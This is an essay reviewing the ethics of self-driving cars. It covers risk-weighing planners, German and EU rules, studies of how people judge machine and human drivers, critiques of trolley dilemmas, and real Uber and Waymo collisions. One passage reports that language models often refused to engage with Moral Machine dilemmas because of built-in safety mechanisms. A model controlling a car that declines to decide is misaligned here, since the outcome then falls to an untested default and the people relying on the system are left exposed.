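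Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and highways. One, which they call selfish, minimised only the car's own risk, and the other ignored risk. As an illustration, they weighted all the principles equally. They examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users.

The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but considerably reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the occupants' risk rose, though it was still higher than the occupants'. The simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, but the two planners caused similar amounts of harm to other road users as a whole, and there were few accidents to compare.

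The simulation did not test responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The results support weighing risks to everyone, but they are not evidence for the traffic-rule principle.

The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to test the software on real streets in a research vehicle called EDGAR, and said future versions would need to take cultural differences into account. A later planner, described in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), can switch between minimising risk from the car's perspective and from that of other road users.

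A planner that uses weights still needs to be tested. It can consider only people the sensors detect, so a car that ignores age in its calculations could still fail the position-swap test if its sensors detect some age groups less reliably.

### What official texts require

Germany has the most specific law on unavoidable harm. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a car's accident-avoidance system to aim to avoid and reduce harm, to put human life first, and to give no weight to personal characteristics.

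Kirchmair (2023) reports in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the bill became law almost unchanged in July 2021. Parliament has since amended the Road Traffic Act several times, most recently in May 2026.

Testers could check that a car protects people before animals, as the priority for human life requires. To test the ban on weighting by personal characteristics, they could swap the positions of two people who differ in gender or age and check that the car behaves the same way. The aim of reducing harm may favour saving more people, but the law does not specify whether a car may kill one person to do so. It is also unclear how the law applies to jaywalkers. Crossing on red is an action and not obviously a personal characteristic, so the law may allow a responsibility term like that of Geisslinger and colleagues.

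The bill also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. Regulators could use these records to find out whether cars avoid some people less often than others.

Kirchmair, a legal scholar in Munich, thinks the law regulates too little to be a model for other countries. He argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, which gives minimising harm a prominent role, perhaps even when it means weighing lives against each other. He also objects to reasoning from criminal cases, because whether a court should punish someone does not settle what a legislature should require of every car. In a 1951 example cited by the German ethics commission, a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded train and kills three workers. Kirchmair's objection is a good reason not to treat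 the commission's doubts about individual guilt as decisive, but it does not remove the separate objection that a bystander has a right not to be sacrificed.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the group treats dilemmas as extreme cases of risk management, calls for shared ethical principles for distributing risk, and wants pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. Unlike these recommendations, the European type-approval rules of 2022 are binding. Their ban on ranking people outside the car below its passengers rules out the selfish planner in an unavoidable collision.

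Other official texts mostly concern how safe a car must be overall. A United Nations framework document, which Geisslinger and colleagues cite, requires that automated vehicles cause no "non-tolerable risk". The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which such vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The 2023 international standard ISO 39003 offers guidance on ethical considerations in designing a fully autonomous car's decisions, but does not prescribe those decisions. A car could meet these standards and still hit either group in the jaywalker case.

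### Language models on the Moral Machine

Some researchers are experimenting with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in driving systems. Engineers do not write explicit weights for such a model's priorities, so they have to question it to find out what those priorities are.

Takemoto gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations. For each one, he calculated the nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) and combined their differences from the human AMCEs into a single distance, *D*. Larger models were generally closer to people. *D* was proportional to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is the model's number of parameters (adjustable values). A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21 percent, so halving it takes a model roughly 1,000 times as large. Size explained only half of the variation between models, and Takemoto had to rely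 on outside estimates of the size of commercial models.

Models that produce extended reasoning before answering also gave answers closer to people's, especially among the smaller models. Newer models were no closer than older ones once size was taken into account, but nearly all the models had appeared in 2024 or 2025.

Takemoto overstates the result by calling it better moral judgement, because the human values include preferences that the meta-principles and German law forbid a car to act on. The human effect for age is 0.49 in favour of the young. A model that ignored age and matched people perfectly on the other eight factors would still have a distance of 0.49. If it learned to favour the young, its distance would shrink, but it would be acting on a preference the law forbids. A regulator would learn more from checking each factor separately than from the combined distance.

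*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to engage with the moral dilemmas because of their built-in safety mechanisms. A chatbot can reasonably decline to choose who should die, but if a model that controls a car gives no instruction, the car keeps moving and the outcome depends on what the rest of the system does by default. Engineers would have to choose that default and test it like any other decision.

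## Do judgements about dilemmas carry over to machines on real roads?

Engineers who turn survey results into tests or weights assume that people judge machines and human drivers by the same moral principles. They also assume that people's answers about staged crashes apply to ordinary traffic.

### The same crash with and without a driver

An early study, *How should autonomous vehicles behave in moral dilemmas?* (2016), compared people's judgements of AV programming with their judgements of human drivers. The aim was to start identifying principles that match public opinion and are ethically defensible.

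Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, ran two experiments on the same question. Participants watched pairs of animations, each showing something a car could do when it could not stop, and chose the more acceptable action. Some saw a human driver and others a self-driving car, from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

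In the first experiment, 184 people watched scenarios in virtual reality, and the type of driver made no significant difference to their judgements in any of the three. In the second, 368 people answered online about a car that could stay on course and hit between one and four pedestrians, or swerve and hit one. When the car drove itself, people in every role found swerving more acceptable once there were two pedestrians ahead. When a human was driving, people who watched as a pedestrian in the car's path found swerving more acceptable only once there were three.

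Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people judge humans and machines largely alike, but want machines to minimise harm a little more consistently. The evidence for this difference is weak. The online study had eight groups of about 46 people each, and the overall difference between judgements of humans and machines was not significant. The finding depends on where each small group's answers crossed a statistical threshold.

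### A lower rating for the same act

Asking people to choose between two actions cannot show whether they think worse of both when a machine performs them. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), the same German team that had studied people's willingness to die for others, asked for ratings instead. Participants read that a vehicle had either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit the pedestrians in its path. They rated the action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

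In the first experiment, with 360 people, the human driver's actions received an average rating of 3.64 and the AV's 3.18. The second, with 755 people, added a version in which the driving system was named Alina. The table shows some of the second experiment's average ratings.

| What happened | Human driver | "Alina" | Unnamed AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person inside died and one pedestrian lived | 3.79 | 3.50 | 3.24 |
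| the person inside died and five pedestrians lived | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.71 |
| one pedestrian died and the person inside lived | 3.12 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| five pedestrians died and the person inside lived | 2.47 | 2.08 | 1.91 |

The unnamed AV scored about half a point less than the human in every row. The ratings therefore fit a simple sum:

rating ≈ *a* (who is driving) + *b* (what happened)

When someone compares two actions by the same driver, *a* cancels out and only *b* matters. So people can apply the same principles to humans and machines, as Kallioinen and colleagues found, and still think worse of the machine whatever it does.

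Earlier research had suggested that people find it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Mayer and colleagues found a small effect in this direction in their first experiment, but not in the larger one.

The lower starting level still matters in practice, because a manufacturer could follow the public's preferred principle exactly and still get a negative rating. With one pedestrian in the road, both of the AV's options score below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, whereas a human who dies to save the pedestrian scores above it. Giving the car a name closed nearly half the gap, so part of the public's disapproval seems unrelated to what the car did.

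One possible reason is that participants can imagine themselves as the driver more easily than as the car. Another is that people excuse a driver who had no time to think. A manufacturer has less claim to that excuse, because its engineers had years to consider the case. Scheutz and Malle, who study moral judgements of robots, measure wrongness separately from blame, and cite the view that someone in a dilemma can act wrongly without deserving blame.

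### Is the dilemma the wrong case to study?

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues argued in 2020 that driverless dilemmas are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. A car in a dilemma must detect it, predict the outcome of each path, and still have enough control to follow the path it chooses. A car with that much information and control could usually have avoided the crash.

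Researchers who use dilemmas accept part of this criticism. Frank and colleagues concede that dilemmas greatly exaggerate the moral decisions AVs will routinely face. They suggest studying questions that are more likely to arise, such as how aggressively a car should overtake, or whether it should speed when a passenger is seriously ill.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, goes further and argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of the limits on what the car can know and the physics of tyres. A car that uses some of its tyres' grip to turn has less left for braking. Suppose grip limits the car to 8 m/s² of total acceleration and it uses 6 to swerve. Only √(8² − 6²), or about 5.3 m/s², remains for braking, so the car needs 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 12.

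Davnall's advice always to brake without swerving may be too strong, though. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 48 metres to stop, but if it swerves at 6 m/s², it can move three metres sideways while travelling about 28 metres forward. Swerving into an empty lane could therefore save someone whom braking alone would not. The advice is more convincing when the car cannot tell what is in the other lane. A car that followed it would not need to rank victims. If it could not stop in time, it would hit whoever was ahead, as it would under a rule against shifting danger onto someone else.

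Uncertainty also changes people's judgements. In 2018 the psychologist Björn Meder and his colleagues reported two experiments with 1,638 people. They varied how likely each path was to cause a collision and sometimes left the odds unknown. Participants tended to regard staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when swerving would have caused less expected harm. By contrast, when deaths are certain, large majorities usually choose the path with fewer victims.

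Kallioinen and colleagues found a related effect in virtual reality. Using a statistical model, they estimated a 99 percent probability that participants would prefer the car to spare two pedestrians by hitting a parked van. The probability was 53 percent when the car had to drive towards a cliff edge instead. The same number of people were in danger both times, but the occupants were more likely to survive hitting the van. A principle that only counts the people on each path leaves out this difference, which mattered a great deal to participants.

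### What dilemmas are good for

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix accepts that engineers must prepare a car even for very rare crashes. But he objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks, where a driving system scores well if its choices match those of survey respondents. Philosophers use dilemmas to compare intuitions. Foot's tram example, for instance, let readers think about harming and helping apart from their existing opinions about abortion. If readers judge two cases differently, the philosopher looks for the feature that explains why. On this account, a dilemma is designed to have no right answer, so matching the majority's answer cannot show that a machine is ethical.

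This is a good argument against scoring a car on whether it swerves into one person to save two, but a weaker one against using the easier cases in the same surveys. The choice between a cyclist and a dog is hardly a dilemma, because utilitarians, deontologists and contractualists all agree that the car should spare the cyclist. A car that hit the cyclist would therefore fail a reasonable test, whatever the survey respondents preferred.

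In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends a larger role for dilemmas. He rejects four arguments for ignoring them, including that such cases will not happen and that they differ morally from real collisions. An unlikely case can still be useful because it isolates a feature that real traffic mixes with many others. Physicists study motion without friction for the same reason.

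Kallioinen and colleagues cite another reply, from Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, who treat dilemmas as illustrations of conflicts that appear only in statistics. For example, suppose a company can program its cars to pass cyclists at 1 metre or 1.5 metres. The wider gap brings the cars closer to oncoming traffic. Over several years, it would reduce cyclists' deaths from ten to six and raise passengers' deaths from two to four. Although no car selects a victim, the company has still chosen between the lives of four cyclists and two passengers.

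The principle of minimising casualties favours the wider gap, which leads to ten deaths instead of twelve. The principle is easier to defend here than for the bystander on the pavement, because each passenger's extra risk is tiny and most passengers also cycle or walk. People who disagree about the bystander might therefore agree about the cyclists.

The comparison with friction has a limit. Physicists can add friction back into their equations because they know how it combines with other forces. But a moral feature may matter more or less depending on which other features are present, and an experiment that varies one feature at a time cannot detect this.

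### Yellow lights and stop signs

Veljko Dubljević, a researcher at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues study ordinary driving, where the worst outcome is a minor accident. In their Agent-Deed-Consequences (ADC) model, a moral judgement combines assessments of the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver followed the rules, and the consequences. These three assessments correspond to virtue ethics (the view that morality is mainly about good character), deontology and utilitarianism.

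Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, mostly in North America. In one story, a parent is rushing to drive a child to school when the light turns yellow. Its eight versions varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school because of a minor crash. A second story, about driving a cat to the vet, also had eight versions. Each participant read one version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

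Following the rules raised the average rating by 2.73 points and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. The reported statistics imply that good character raised it by about 2.1. In the school story, a caring parent who sped up scored 4.59, almost the same as an abusive parent who stopped (4.67). The features also interacted in ways that isolated cases don't reveal. A good outcome added about 2.1 points for a good driver but only 0.8 for a bad one.

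Almost all of the evidence comes from the school story, where differences between versions explained about half of the variation in ratings. In the cat story they explained about 8 percent, which was not statistically significant.

Pflanzer and colleagues also used a questionnaire to sort participants into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists. They expected each group to give most weight to its own theory's main concern, but found no significant difference between the groups. In the AlphaGalileo press release *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Dubljević says that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" and that the findings can therefore be generalised.

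That conclusion is too strong. With 37 deontologists and eight versions of the school story, only about five deontologists read each version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The labels are also doubtful. The "virtue ethicists" rated the importance of character at 6.02 out of 7 on average and consequences at 5.93, so many of them probably care about both. The paper also calls for tests with other professions, languages and cultures before anyone generalises.

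### When the verdict changes with the format

*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up study, answers some of these doubts and raises a new one. The researchers gave slightly adapted versions of the two stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-animated clips. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating.

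| Feature | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| good rather than bad character | 1.06 | 3.72 |
| following rather than breaking the rule | −1.37 | 1.66 |
| no collision rather than a collision | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule higher than those who followed it, whereas the philosophers had done the opposite a year earlier. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that readers may have seen rolling past a stop sign as a trivial offence compared with the rest of the story.

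The ethicists were split almost evenly between the three theories, and again their theory made no significant difference to how they weighed the features. This is better evidence of agreement than the first study's. But this agreement is of limited use to an engineer if the shared judgement about rule-breaking reverses when people watch a clip instead of reading a paragraph.

In a second experiment, 146 students each watched 15 clips on a screen that surrounded them. Character again had the largest effect on the students' own judgements, at 3.27 points, compared with 0.88 for following the rules and 0.73 for the outcome. The clips made a large effect of character more likely because they opened with scenes such as a parent mistreating a child.

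None of these stories included a self-driving car, and character, which had the most consistent effect, is the feature a car most clearly lacks. Cecchini and colleagues think driving style could stand in for character, since people may see a car as aggressive or considerate from how it brakes and gives way. The suggestion is reasonable but untested. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) similarly recommends training cars to behave as a driver with practical wisdom would, especially cars whose software learns by copying human driving.

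The stories also include what happened after each decision, which the driver could not have known. A parent who speeds up at a yellow light takes the same risk whether or not a crash follows. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge the driver more harshly if there is a crash, and that a car's decisions should be judged by the risk at the time.

### What happened in real collisions

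Li and colleagues report that the major companies expect self-driving cars eventually to have no accidents, but accept that today's cars may, in rare cases, face an unavoidable collision. Operators have mostly treated braking as the way to handle such cases. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, said that his team had not yet encountered a trolley problem and that the answer would almost always be to brake hard.

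The best-documented death is that of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to LaCroix, the software apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management and listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor.

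The investigators were asking what had caused the crash and did not have to decide whom the car should have protected. The principle about traffic rules is still relevant, though in a way its supporters did not intend. Software that does not account for jaywalkers protects them less, even though there is no sign that anyone at Uber decided they deserve less protection.

In October 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat well known in its neighbourhood. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away from the kerb. In response, a city supervisor called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars. The practical question was whether the car could detect a small animal beneath it and wait. Sparing the cat would have endangered nobody, so the principle of putting people before animals was irrelevant.

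On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

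The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, investigated whether the car had been cautious enough given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children. The incident did not involve a choice between the child and anyone else, so neither the number of casualties nor the child's right of way was at issue.

Waymo's own figures show why the regulator's question matters. Driving about 1 mph slower before the child was visible would have prevented the collision. For a given braking force and distance, the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds is constant. Here it is at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. If the car had been in the same place when the child appeared but travelling at just under 16 mph, it would have stopped in time.

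Equal treatment is the only principle clearly connected to this case, and applying it can give the wrong result, because Tang and colleagues' formula penalises the extra care around children that the regulator was asking about.
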